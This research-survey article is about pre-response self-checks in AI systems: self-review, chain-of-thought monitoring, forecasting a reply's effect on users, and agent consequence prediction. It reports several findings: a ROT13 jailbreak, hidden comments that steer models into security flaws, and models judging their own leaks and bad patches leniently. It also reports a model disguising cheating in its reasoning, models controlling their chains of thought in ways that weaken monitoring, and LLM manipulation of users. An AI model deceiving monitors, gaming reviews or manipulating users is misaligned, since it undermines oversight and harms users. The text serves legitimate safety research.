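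Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) used critique and revision only during training. A model critiqued and revised its own replies according to written principles, then learned from the revised versions. In Self-Refine (2023), the model critiques and revises its reply at the time of use. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) criticises methods like Self-Refine for confining the model to fixed steps and for using models that have never learned the safety rules. Self-review is nevertheless common in programming, where, as Khullar and colleagues note, coding agents write changes and then review them.

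### Reasoning over a written policy

Deliberative alignment is a training method that teaches a model to do the review in its reasoning, before it answers. OpenAI introduced it in December 2024 for its o-series models.

OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data. It then adds the relevant part of its safety policy to the model's instructions and collects the reasoning and answers it produces. A second model, which also has the policy, filters out poor examples. OpenAI removes the policy from the instructions in the remaining examples and fine-tunes the reasoning model on them. Because the model must produce the same reasoning without being given the policy, it learns both the policy's contents and how to apply them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that the second model scores highly.

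With earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, developers used the written rules only to produce training labels, so the model had to work out the rules from many examples.

OpenAI illustrates the method with a request written in ROT13, a simple code that replaces each letter with another. The user told the model to answer without printing the decoded message. In its reasoning, the o1 model decoded the message and found a request for payment methods the police could not trace. It compared the request with the policy on helping people break the law, then refused. A filter that searched the prompt for suspicious words would have found none. In OpenAI's tests, o1 resisted more attacks than the older GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests, though this training is not the only difference between the two models.

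In the medicine case, a policy might tell the model to respect users' decisions about their health but not to encourage them to stop prescribed treatment without medical advice. The model could then reason that the user's request not to be lectured should affect the tone and length of the reply, but not whether it mentions the danger, and so include the warning in its first draft. If the policy didn't cover medicines, the model would have to identify the danger without that guidance.

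OpenAI still uses reasoning in this way. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), reasoning allows its models to follow specific guidelines and policies. Other researchers have adapted the method for open models. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) describes several such projects, including one that mixed refusals with mathematics problems to reduce unnecessary refusals. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) replaces detailed rules with simple ones and example cases. In one of the paper's examples, a small model trained this way reasoned correctly about a harmful request and refused it. A version trained only to refuse also refused it, without reasoning, so the example does not show that reasoning improved the decision.

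Reasoning about safety also doesn't guarantee a safe answer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the safety reasoning of other models. The trained models still complied with some harmful requests, and their unsafe replies tended to include the kind of reasoning they had learned. These models are far weaker than OpenAI's, so we can infer little about GPT-6 Astra from their failure rates. But the results show that a model can learn to write a safety review without always acting on it.

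### Interrupting and rewinding a reply

Fu and colleagues built Self-Sanitize, which checks a reply while the model is writing it. A small classifier, or probe, reads the activations from one of the later layers at every token and estimates how likely the reply is to be harmful and what type of harm it involves.

Averaging over recent tokens delays the alarm, so the system always holds back the latest part of the reply. Suppose it holds back 20 tokens and the alarm goes off at token 100. The user has received the first 80 tokens, and the system deletes the other 20. It then adds an instruction to the conversation on how to repair this type of harm and makes the model continue from token 81, so the user sees only a short pause.

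Fu and colleagues tested how well the system prevents privacy leaks in four open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. They tried to make the models reveal private examples from the prompt, guess personal attributes from someone's comments, and repeat confidential parts of an earlier conversation. The table compares Self-Sanitize with three other defences, averaged over the four models. In Self-Evaluation, a model assesses the safety of the dialogue, and in Self-Defend, another copy of the model reviews the conversation in parallel. Lower scores are better in the three columns about leaks, and higher scores in the last two.

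| Defence | Private examples | Personal attributes | Earlier conversation | Conversation quality (1 to 10) | Legitimate questions about examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 | 45.0 | 28.8 | 7.05 | 43.4 |
| Safety fine-tuning | 41.9 | 50.3 | 2.8 | 6.87 | 40.5 |
| Self-Evaluation | 27.2 | 30.2 | 2.5 | 6.09 | 30.9 |
| Self-Defend | 10.4 | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.17 | 18.4 |
| Self-Sanitize | 7.9 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 7.04 | 42.0 |

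Self-Sanitize leaked the least on average and hardly affected ordinary answers. Its classifier was about 97% accurate and usually flagged a problem within ten tokens. The system increased computation by about 2% and delay by about 8%.

Self-Sanitize was not the best defence for every model. On LLaMA-2, it scored 20.0 on private examples, where lower is better, while Self-Defend scored 0.1. But Self-Defend achieved this by making the model almost useless, and the model's score on legitimate questions fell from 23.2 to 0.2.

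This method works well for privacy leaks because the harm is in particular words, such as a name or an address. In the medicine case, the harm comes mainly from a missing warning. Developers would need to train the classifier on replies that encourage people to stop treatment. If it flagged "so there's no reason to keep taking it", the system could delete those words and have the model continue with a warning. But if the user had already received "Stopping sounds like a great decision", the rest of the reply would have to contradict it.

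### The comparison with human speech

Fu and colleagues based Self-Sanitize on work by the psycholinguist Willem Levelt, who described in 1983 how people correct themselves in conversation. Speakers monitor what they are saying, interrupt themselves when they notice a problem, hesitate briefly and then repair it. Self-Sanitize follows the same sequence. Fu and colleagues note that people don't stop to reflect after every word, so they use a small classifier that runs in parallel instead of repeatedly questioning the model.

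The comparison between Self-Sanitize and Levelt's theory of speech is only partly accurate. Levelt proposed that speakers check their own speech with the same system they use to understand other people, so they can notice almost any kind of mistake. Because the classifier in Self-Sanitize detects only the types of harm in its training data, a model that rereads its draft is closer to Levelt's account in this respect. His theory does include something similar to holding back tokens, since speakers can also catch an error in their inner speech before they say it aloud.

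### Starting again

A system that holds back the whole reply can discard it and generate another. This often works because the software picks tokens partly by chance. Pathmanathan and Huang had their models answer each harmful request eight times. In a significant fraction of the cases where a single answer had been unsafe, more than half of the eight were safe.

If a model answers a request safely 60% of the time, the probability of getting at least one safe answer in eight is

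1 − 0.4⁸ ≈ 0.999

The system still has to identify a safe answer, and the obvious methods did badly. Choosing at random made almost no difference. Choosing the answer that was most certain according to the model's probabilities raised the success rate of attacks by an average of 46% to 87%, depending on the test. A model's confidence in an answer can therefore be a very poor guide to whether it is safe to send.

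Pathmanathan and Huang found a better method by comparing each trained model with its version from before the safety training. They ran both versions on all eight answers and chose the answer for which the two versions' activations differed most at the last token. The idea is that unsafe answers come from habits the training failed to change. This method reduced the success rate of attacks by an average of 28% to 35%, but it also lowered scores on a mathematics test by about 8% and on a knowledge test by about 11%. The system chose after the answers were complete, but it could do so before sending one.

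In the medicine case, starting the draft again would help if a fair share of the possible replies mentioned the danger. If the user's request for encouragement made nearly all of them cheerful, asking for a specific revision would work better.

### Why models are lenient with their own work

A review is useful only if the model judges its work fairly. Khullar and colleagues tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI do so. The models rated the same action when it appeared in a user's message in a fresh conversation, in the model's own previous turn, or in the turn in which the model had just acted. The researchers also compared the models' ratings of their own actions with their ratings of other models' actions.

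The main tests covered four situations:

- **Correct code:** models wrote patches for real software problems and rated whether the patches worked.
- **Secure code:** the researchers hid comments in the code that told models to introduce security flaws, and kept only the patches in which the models had done so.
- **Computer use:** models rated the risk of actions in 200 prepared scenarios, half of them involving phishing or scam emails.
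- **Confidential emails:** an agent that faced replacement could leak company documents.

All the models were more lenient with their own work in at least some of the tests. In one of the code tests, this made them five times as likely to approve a patch that followed the hidden comments. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large shifts towards strictness were five to ten times rarer than large shifts towards leniency.

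Outside a fresh context, models raised their ratings of failing patches more than those of working ones, so their ratings separated the two less well, as the first section described. An equal rise in all ratings would matter less, because a developer could require a higher score.

GPT-5 became worse at judging its own patches in the formats that presented them as its own work, but Claude Sonnet 4's ratings of GPT-5's patches kept an AUROC of 0.99 in the same formats, so the conversation format does not fully explain the decline. Models could also recognise their own bad patches in a fresh conversation, so missing knowledge does not explain it either.

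Khullar and colleagues suggest that writing something commits a model to it, so that its later judgement stays consistent with what it wrote, much as people defend their own choices. They add that training models to behave like coherent agents may encourage this. The explanation is plausible, but the experiments did not test it. The explanation would also require models to recognise their own work in some way. Lindsey's experiments suggest that they sometimes can, since Claude usually disowned an inserted word that did not fit its earlier activations.

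The bias can also affect actions the model did not generate. In the computer-use test, models lowered their risk ratings even though the researchers had prepared the actions in advance. The effect was much less consistent for essays written by others. When the researchers presented these essays as a model's own work, three of the ten models became more lenient on average and seven became stricter.

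The best remedy is to move the draft and any necessary background into a new conversation and present them as material from the user. This takes more computation than a follow-up question because the system can't reuse its earlier work on the conversation. Telling the model that someone else wrote the draft made little difference, usually less than half a point out of ten. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently help.

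Developers also need to test self-review on work the model has just produced. If they used a fixed set of other models' patches, the review could appear far more reliable than it would be in use. All these tests used short tasks, so they don't show how strong the bias would be after an agent has worked for hours.

### Does a second look add anything?

Early research on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues asked models to recheck their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback. The models often failed to improve and sometimes did worse, because they replaced correct answers with wrong ones. The researchers also noted that some earlier successes had used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), which Khullar and colleagues cite, found that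 models could correct an error in someone else's text but miss the same error in their own output.

Models that reason before answering are trained with reinforcement learning to reach correct answers, and one way to do this is to catch and fix mistakes before responding. OpenAI reports that its models learn through training to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. The early results therefore no longer show what current models can do. Cao and colleagues' experiment also showed that models' ratings of their own work can usefully guide a decision to try again. But better reasoning has not removed the leniency that Khullar and colleagues found. Reinforcement learning also works best where a program can check the answer, which is hard when the question is whether medical advice will harm the person who follows it.

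Rereading a draft can help because the model may not have used all the available facts the first time, even though rereading adds no new ones. The benefit depends on whether the model makes different mistakes when reviewing than it made when drafting.

Suppose that 80% of drafts are sound, and that a review approves 95% of the sound drafts and 30% of the faulty ones. The probability that an approved draft is sound is

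(0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

A draft that passes two reviews has about a 0.98 probability of being sound if the second review makes its mistakes independently of the first. If later reviews always repeat the first verdict, the probability stays at 0.93 no matter how many the system runs.

Reviews by the same model will usually fall between these extremes. The second verdict should be more independent if the model reviews the draft in a fresh conversation or solves the problem again without seeing the draft. Asking a different question can also help, such as what the user would do after reading the reply. New evidence has to come from elsewhere, for instance from running tests on the code, looking up a source or asking the user.

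In the medicine case, the model could find the missing warning by rereading its draft, because it already has information about the user's plan and the dangers of stopping some medicines. It could not work out which medicine the user takes, so only asking the user would show how serious the danger is. In the database case, rereading the command would not show that it also deletes invoices.

### What a written review can leave out

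Even a careful review may not mention what determined the verdict. Researchers call written reasoning, or a chain of thought, faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. To test this, they can add something to a prompt, measure whether it changes the answers, and check whether a reader can tell from the reasoning that it did.

OpenAI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could detect influences on GPT-6 Astra's answers by reading Astra's reasoning. In one test, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. This made the influence harder to detect than in Sol's own reasoning, even when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length. However, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did. In all these tests, Sol read the reasoning after the answers had been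 written.

The review could go wrong in the same way in the medicine case. The model might justify its cheerful draft by citing patients' right to make their own decisions, when it actually left out the warning because the user asked for encouragement.

Across all of OpenAI's tests, Astra's reasoning revealed less than Sol's mainly because it was shorter and sometimes almost empty. Much of the difference disappeared when Astra reasoned at greater length. Wording also mattered in tests with impossible coding tasks, where Astra often described a way of cheating as ordinary code organisation, while Sol was more likely to say it was getting around a restriction. OpenAI does not regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment.

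A model can also write reasoning that has nothing to do with its answer. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as reassuring. By September, Astra had much more control. OpenAI gave models instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. When the reasoning was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. Sol did so in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. One instruction was to think about anything except the question, which asked for an official's name. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk and then gave the correct name.

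That question required only recall. OpenAI's tests suggest that Astra cannot yet hide the reasoning it needs for a harder problem inside unrelated text. Written reasoning should therefore be more informative when the model could not have found the answer without it. A short judgement about whether a draft is acceptable may not require written reasoning.

The range of problems that models can solve without written reasoning is also growing. Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models can do more without written reasoning when their initial training makes them better at predicting text. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what it writes. The researchers expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *How AI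 systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reports a similar trend from its tests of unreleased models.

A gate can reasonably hold back a draft when the review raises a specific objection, but a favourable review is weaker evidence that the draft is safe. In the medicine case, the system could test the influence of the user's request for encouragement directly by generating several replies to the original message and several to a version without that request. If the warning appeared regularly only in the second set, the request was probably suppressing it, whatever explanation the model gave. This test would take more computation than a single review, and the developer would have to know which part of the message to remove.

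## How can a system predict what its answer will do to the user?

The cheerful draft in the medicine case could harm the user even if every statement in it is true. To catch that harm, the system has to estimate what the user will believe, feel or do after reading the draft, then judge whether that effect is acceptable. This judgement is difficult because good advice also changes people's minds.

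### Kinds of influence

The Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines persuasion as any influence meant to change a person's beliefs or behaviour. In its terms, persuasion is rational when its aims are open and it gives the person reasons and evidence to weigh, while manipulation bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) puts more weight on secrecy, describing a manipulative assistant as one that pursues an aim the user has not agreed to and has no reason to suspect.

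*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes flattery as excessive agreement with the user. Such agreement may change nothing and leave a mistaken belief in place. Dependence builds up over many conversations, as the user hands over decisions they used to make or relies on the system for support they used to get from other people.

The table applies these distinctions to the medicine case.

| Influence | Possible reply | What the system would have to predict |
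|---|---|---|
| Informing | Some medicines are dangerous to stop abruptly | Whether the user will understand and believe this |
| Persuading | Openly argues for calling the doctor first | Whether the reasons will change the user's plan |
| Manipulating | Suggests that only a selfish parent would take this risk | Whether guilt will change the plan where reasons would not |
| Flattering | Praises the decision as brave | Whether the user will become surer than the facts justify |
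| Fostering dependence | Offers to replace the doctor's check-ups | Whether the user will consult doctors less in the coming months |

A forecast of the outcome alone could miss what is wrong with either reply. The manipulative one might keep the user safe, and the flattering one might have no measurable effect on someone who has already decided to stop. A system therefore needs to examine how a reply influences the user as well as what happens as a result.

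A system can predict some of an answer's effect on the user from its text. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) measures one kind of flattery by comparing a personalised reply with a generic one. A judge scores how far the user's stated preference has shifted the assessment, on a scale from 5 (no influence) to 1 (heavily skewed). A system could make this comparison before sending a draft, but the score measures the reply, not its effect on the user.

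### The steps of a forecast

To predict an answer's effect, the system first has to infer the user's state from the conversation. In the medicine case, the user has stated their plan and the kind of reply they want. They may also believe that feeling well means they no longer need the drug, but the system can only guess.

Next, the system forecasts what will happen under each candidate. Suppose it estimates that if it sends no reply, there is a 70% chance that the user will stop the medicine this week without consulting anyone. It might predict 85% after the cheerful draft and 40% after a friendly reply that mentions the danger. The cheerful draft raises the chance by 15 percentage points and the warning lowers it by 30. Since the warning has twice as much influence, a rule that only minimised influence would choose the cheerful draft.

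The last step is to compare each forecast with what the user would endorse on reflection. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that people have several layers of preferences that can conflict, from immediate wants to practical goals, identity and lasting values. For example, a reply can satisfy a user's immediate wish not to be lectured but undermine their goal of staying healthy, which is probably more lasting.

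Predicting whether the user will like the reply would be easier, and AI developers already train preference models to predict which replies people prefer, but approval is a poor substitute for the user's considered judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) tested a preference model by having it choose among replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The preference model sometimes chose a reply that could weaken the user's control over their own decisions when a better one was available. The tendency was not strong, but according to the study, ratings of momentary satisfaction may miss longer-term effects.

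Preference models can also mispredict what people like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined features such as excessive agreement, wordiness and vagueness. These features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's choices. A system that relied on such a model could overrate the cheerful draft.

### Penalising shifts in preference

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) gives a formal version of this comparison. A recommender system chooses which videos or posts to show a user. If it learns to maximise engagement over a long period, it can increase engagement by making the user's preferences easier to satisfy.

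The researchers represent the user's preferences at time t as a list of numbers, u_t, and the chosen item as another list, x_t. The value of the item to the user is

r(u_t, x_t) = u_t · x_t

Suppose the two numbers in u stand for interest in cooking and in conspiracy theories. A user starts at (2, −1) and reaches (1, 3) after months of recommendations. A conspiracy video, x = (0, 1), now has a value of 3 but would have had a value of −1 at the start. The difference of 4 measures how much of the system's apparent success depends on having changed the user.

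To discourage such changes, the system also has to score well by preferences it did not create. It maximises the expected total of

r(u_t, x_t) + ν₁ r(u_0, x_t) + ν₂ r(u_t^nat, x_t)

Here u_0 is the user's initial preferences, and u_t^nat is the preferences the user would have developed "naturally". The constants ν₁ and ν₂ weight the two terms. Nobody can observe the natural preferences, so Carroll and colleagues approximate them with the preferences a user would develop if recommendations were random.

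They tested the method on simulated users whose true preferences they knew. The table shows the value of the recommendations by each standard.

| System | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| With penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty reduced value, as measured by current preferences, by about 30%. Its gains by the other two standards are unsurprising, because the researchers trained the system on exactly those measures. They also designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, so the results are only weak evidence of how often real recommenders manipulate people.

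For a self-check, the more useful test was forecasting the shifts before deployment. The researchers trained a model on the simulated users' past choices and used it to predict how preferences would change under new recommenders. It ranked the systems correctly but overestimated the scores of the manipulative ones. In this experiment, the forecast was therefore least accurate for the systems a gate would most need to catch. When the researchers trained an unpenalised system inside the forecast model, its predicted combined score was 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. For the penalised system, the predicted score of 15.15 was close to the true score of 15.52.

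### Which preferences should be the baseline?

The formula's result depends on which of the user's preferences are used to score each step, and the mathematics does not determine that choice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give the example of Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he came to believe them. The first attempt to convert him scores −100 by his original preferences. Every later conspiracy video scores +100 by his new preferences, so the total is positive after three steps. A system that maximizes this total, scoring each step by what Bob wants at the time, will therefore convert him.

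The researchers compare eight possible objectives and find a flaw in every one. The table applies six of them to the medicine case.

| Preferences that set the standard | General weakness | Possible result in the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user has at each moment | Rewards making users easier to please | Praise scores well for as long as the user feels well |
| Those the user ends up with | Permits any influence that succeeds | Persuading the user not to worry about symptoms counts as success |
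| Those the user starts with | Locks in early views | The user wants encouragement, so the system provides it |
| Those the user would develop without the system | Rules out improving on that course | The user would have stopped anyway, so praise looks harmless |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it | The designers rank health above the wish not to be lectured |
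| Every set the user could come to hold | Often permits only inaction | A version of the user who resents any warning can veto it |

One of the other two objectives forbids any change from the natural course, which often rules out useful help. The other makes the system ignore the future, but it still permits influence that works immediately, such as clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a single correct objective exists, but point out that people help each other acceptably without one. The medicine case is easier than Bob's in one respect, because Bob's two selves want different things, while the user who stops a medicine may just lack a fact. A system can supply that fact without deciding which of the user's preferences should prevail. But if the user understands the danger and still wants to stop, the conflict returns.

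### How well can models predict a change of belief?

Shen and colleagues measured belief change in 1,035 people from the United States and the United Kingdom. Each participant chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing, and rated a related statement on a slider from 0 to 100. For the investing question, the statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even at high risk. The participant then discussed the question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns and rated the statement again.

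In some conditions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a hidden aim, harmful or beneficial, and told it to use manipulative tactics. They also varied whether it received the participant's profile. They told participants about the hidden aims afterwards.

They first applied existing methods for detecting manipulation to the finished conversations. Of nine scores, eight had almost no correlation with the size of the belief change (−0.05 to 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of 0.14. The methods may still detect manipulative language well, but that language was a poor predictor of how much people's beliefs changed.

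The researchers then asked four models to predict each participant's second rating from the conversation, the statement and the first rating. The correlation between predicted and actual change in rating ranged from 0.38 for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 0.46 for GPT-4o. The best result accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that change between people.

The models could to some extent rank people by how much their beliefs had changed, but their estimates of the amount were hardly better than guessing "no change" for everyone. That guess would have been wrong by about 16 points on average, because beliefs moved by that much in one direction or the other. GPT-4o's average error was 14.3 points, and the other three models' average errors were between 15.6 and 16.6.

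All these predictions were retrospective. A gate would have to predict a draft's effect before the user responds, usually without a slider rating of the user's current belief. It would also have to predict which of two drafts would have the better effect, which the experiment did not test. The four models are well behind today's best, so newer ones may do better. But the study measured beliefs only immediately after the conversation, and a gate would often need to predict what the user does a week later.

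### Attempting to manipulate and succeeding

Akbulut and colleagues measured attempts at manipulation and their effects separately, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. In one condition, the researchers instructed the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal without that instruction and told it not to deceive. A third group read information cards that also favoured one side.

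An automated judge measured attempts at manipulation by checking the policy conversations for eight tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies when the model was instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not. The researchers measured effects by recording whether participants changed their view and whether they would act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

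The large difference in tactics often did not significantly change the effect on people. On policy questions, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did on three of four measures, but neither was significantly more effective than the other. With explicit instructions to manipulate, however, the model strengthened existing views more often in the investment task and reversed people's preferences more often in the health task.

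Some tactics may backfire. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in the model's favour, while disparaging other groups was correlated with more. These correlations are exploratory and do not show causation. For example, the model may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

A system needs two separate checks before it responds. The first looks for attempts to manipulate the user, which are objectionable even if they fail. The system can find these in the draft without predicting anything. The second forecasts the draft's effect on the user, because a draft with no recognisable tactic can still have a large effect that only a forecast could reveal. The forecast cannot show that the influence is harmful, because the same measures would also register a change of mind caused by honest evidence.

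The model had the most influence on investment decisions and the least on health, and participants in India usually responded differently from those in the other two countries. A forecaster tested only on American investors might therefore be unreliable for a patient in India.

### Searching for the consequences of advice

Advice can also affect people who never see the conversation. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reactive Safety*, built a system that looks for such effects before revising a draft. It works as follows:

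1. A model drafts a reply.
2. A second model, which can be a copy of the first, lists events that could follow if someone acted on the reply. It then lists what could follow from those events, and so on. It labels each event by likelihood, severity and whether it would occur within days, months or years.
3. The system selects the most likely and severe events and identifies groups of people they would affect.
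4. The second model describes how each group would be affected and what would concern them.
5. The first model uses this feedback to revise the draft.

The search stops at a fixed depth or when all the new events are unlikely. The number of events grows quickly with depth. If each event led to three others, four levels would contain 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 events. In the medicine case, the search might go from stopping the drug to a relapse, and then to an accident at work. The affected groups could include the user's family and colleagues.

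Sun and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write 100 test scenarios in which a harmless-looking request could lead to indirect harm. Their method improved identification of such requests by more than 20%. However, human annotators labelled the scenarios using possible consequences generated by a language model. The test may therefore partly measure how closely one model's predicted consequences match another's.

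The researchers also used GPT-4o to compare revised replies with those from other methods on three existing safety tests. Against a method in which several models debate the answer, the revised replies won 92%, 76% and 54% of comparisons with a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna model, and 99%, 61% and 50% with GPT-4o-mini. Both models were already modest in ability when the study appeared, and the Vicuna version was "uncensored". Many of the test requests were openly harmful, so a reply could win without any prediction of long-term consequences.

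The study did not check its forecasts systematically against real outcomes. Its one historical example was the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's software detected official tests and temporarily reduced emissions. The researchers described the plan without names or dates, and the system predicted investigations and public anger. But the models' training data probably included accounts of the scandal, and removing the names would not undo that training. A single case with a known bad outcome also cannot show how often the method predicts disasters that never happen.

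Of the errors in the predicted events, 71.6% involved faulty links between cause and effect. A correct prediction did not always lead to a good revision. When one user asked how long a getaway driver should wait during a robbery, the system predicted the harm, but its revised reply still gave advice on the timing. The effects of a tool action can be easier to predict, because a system can sometimes inspect the database or files that the action would change.

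### Testing replies on simulated users

A system can also estimate a reply's effect by having a model play the user. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, November 2026) simulates people with mental health problems. One model turns a patient profile into a network of causes and effects, such as fear making it hard to concentrate. A second model plays the patient, and its training rewards conversations from which the first model can reconstruct the network.

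Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and rated SimAI the most authentic of four simulators, with an average of 4.60 out of 5. It scored 3.87 for staying consistently in role, below the best competitor's 4.47. Li and colleagues then tested three models with 42 simulated users in long conversations. GPT-4o was the riskiest and Claude Opus 4.5 the safest. The failures resembled those that experts had found by playing vulnerable users themselves.

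These ratings show that the simulated patients seem realistic to people who know the field. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings do not prove that the networks match what drives real patients, or that the safety results would hold for real users. The training reward is similarly limited because it measures whether a conversation fits the network, not whether the network is right.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger project that also covers ordinary users. It tested ten leading models in 48,540 six-turn conversations with simulated teenagers and adults. Each conversation tested for one of 809 behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect or making value judgements for them. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful ones in only 53.1%. The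 simulated users were deliberately trying to make the models fail, so these results don't give failure rates for everyday use.

Experts agreed with ImpactBench's automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed. This agreement supports the judge's assessments of what the models did, but it isn't evidence of effects on users, because no users were involved.

Both projects test models in advance. A gate could in principle show each draft to a simulation of the current user and examine the reaction. To justify this, developers would first need to compare simulated reactions with those of real people who received the same replies. The before-and-after ratings that Shen and colleagues collected could be used for this comparison.

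### Routing conversations that show distress

Some deployed systems use a simpler check. They classify the user's apparent state and change how they respond. In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, such as those where it detected signs of acute distress. OpenAI said it would do this because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently.

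Later that month, ChatGPT's head, Nick Turley, said that OpenAI had begun testing the router (quoted in Willison, 2025). He said that the switch applies to single messages and that ChatGPT will say which model is active if asked. The Decoder pointed out that the router now covered emotional topics in general, not just acute distress. heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was unclear how sensitive a topic had to be to trigger the switch.

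The best-known figure from this period comes from OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which reports that an update on 3 October reduced replies that fell short of the company's standards for mental and emotional distress by 65% to 80%. OpenAI did this by changing ChatGPT's default model, with advice from more than 170 mental health experts, so the figure does not measure the router's effect. It also describes the quality of replies, not whether users fared better.

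OpenAI defined those standards in detailed guides to good and bad replies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts, self-harm and unhealthy emotional attachment to the model among the topics the guides cover. These conversations are a small share of the total, so the choice of threshold matters a lot.

Routing happens before the first token, so it does not predict what a particular reply will do. It would probably not help in the medicine case, because the user is cheerful and shows no distress. The danger comes from the combination of their plan and the model's approval.

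### Manipulation, privacy and paternalism

Predictions of how an answer will affect a user can help prevent manipulation, but they can also be used to manipulate the user. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that a model that knows a user's values, biases and emotional weaknesses could choose the arguments most likely to work on them. It could also gradually shift what they want towards whatever is profitable. With a very small change to the software, a company could make a system that blocks harmful candidate answers send the most influential one instead.

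Avoiding explicit forecasts would not remove this danger. As the recommender experiments showed, a system trained for long-term engagement can learn to shift users' preferences without anyone asking it to predict them. A sensible precaution is to use the forecast only to reject drafts, never to choose the most influential one or to reward the system in training. This is still not completely safe, because a system that keeps generating drafts until one passes will tend to select those whose influence the forecaster cannot detect.

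Inferring that someone is lonely, ill or confused also intrudes on their privacy, particularly if the system stores the result. Developers can limit the intrusion by using only the current conversation and deleting the inference afterwards. Leaving out other data may reduce accuracy only slightly. When Shen and colleagues gave the four models participants' demographic details and personality scores, only DeepSeek's predictions improved clearly, with the correlation rising from 0.38 to 0.42. But a distress router still has to assess everyone to find the few people who need help, so the assessment isn't voluntary even if the system deletes the results.

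The third objection is that a system should not decide what is good for an adult. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that promotes a position and tries to influence users. Many wanted it to leave the decision to them. This is a good reason not to withhold information or steer people covertly, but it does not favour the cheerful draft, which also influences the user. If the reply mentions the danger and asks which medicine it is, it gives the user a fact they need and leaves the decision to them. Repeating the warning in every reply would be much harder to defend if the user has understood the risk and still wants to stop.

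A system can sometimes tell users about an influence instead of blocking it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested an interface that identifies manipulative tactics and hidden aims during a conversation and explains them to the user. In an experiment with 488 people, those who saw the explanations shifted 78% less towards the AI agent's aim than those who did not. They also considered its advice more biased and less useful. But every agent in the experiment had a harmful aim, so the results do not show whether false alarms would make people distrust honest advice, such as a warning about their medicine.

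## How can an agent predict what an action will do before taking it?

A system can often simulate or copy whatever an action would change, which it cannot do with a user's mind. Roboticists built checks of this kind before language-model agents existed. In *Towards an ethical robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a small mobile robot a consequence engine, which simulates the robot, its surroundings and the other robots nearby. The engine runs alongside the robot's normal controller and can rule out actions or recommend others. *Experiments in artificial culture* describes a typical set-up, in which the engine simulates 30 possible next actions, each 10 seconds ahead, and starts again every half second.

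In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Winfield (2014) reports that the robot always kept a second robot, which stood in for a human, out of a virtual hole. When two such robots headed for danger at once, it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. It had time to save one, but it kept switching between the two. In *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind*, Winfield (2018) describes five runs in which two robots with consequence engines approached each other. In one, each wrongly predicted that the other would go straight on, and both turned into each other's path.

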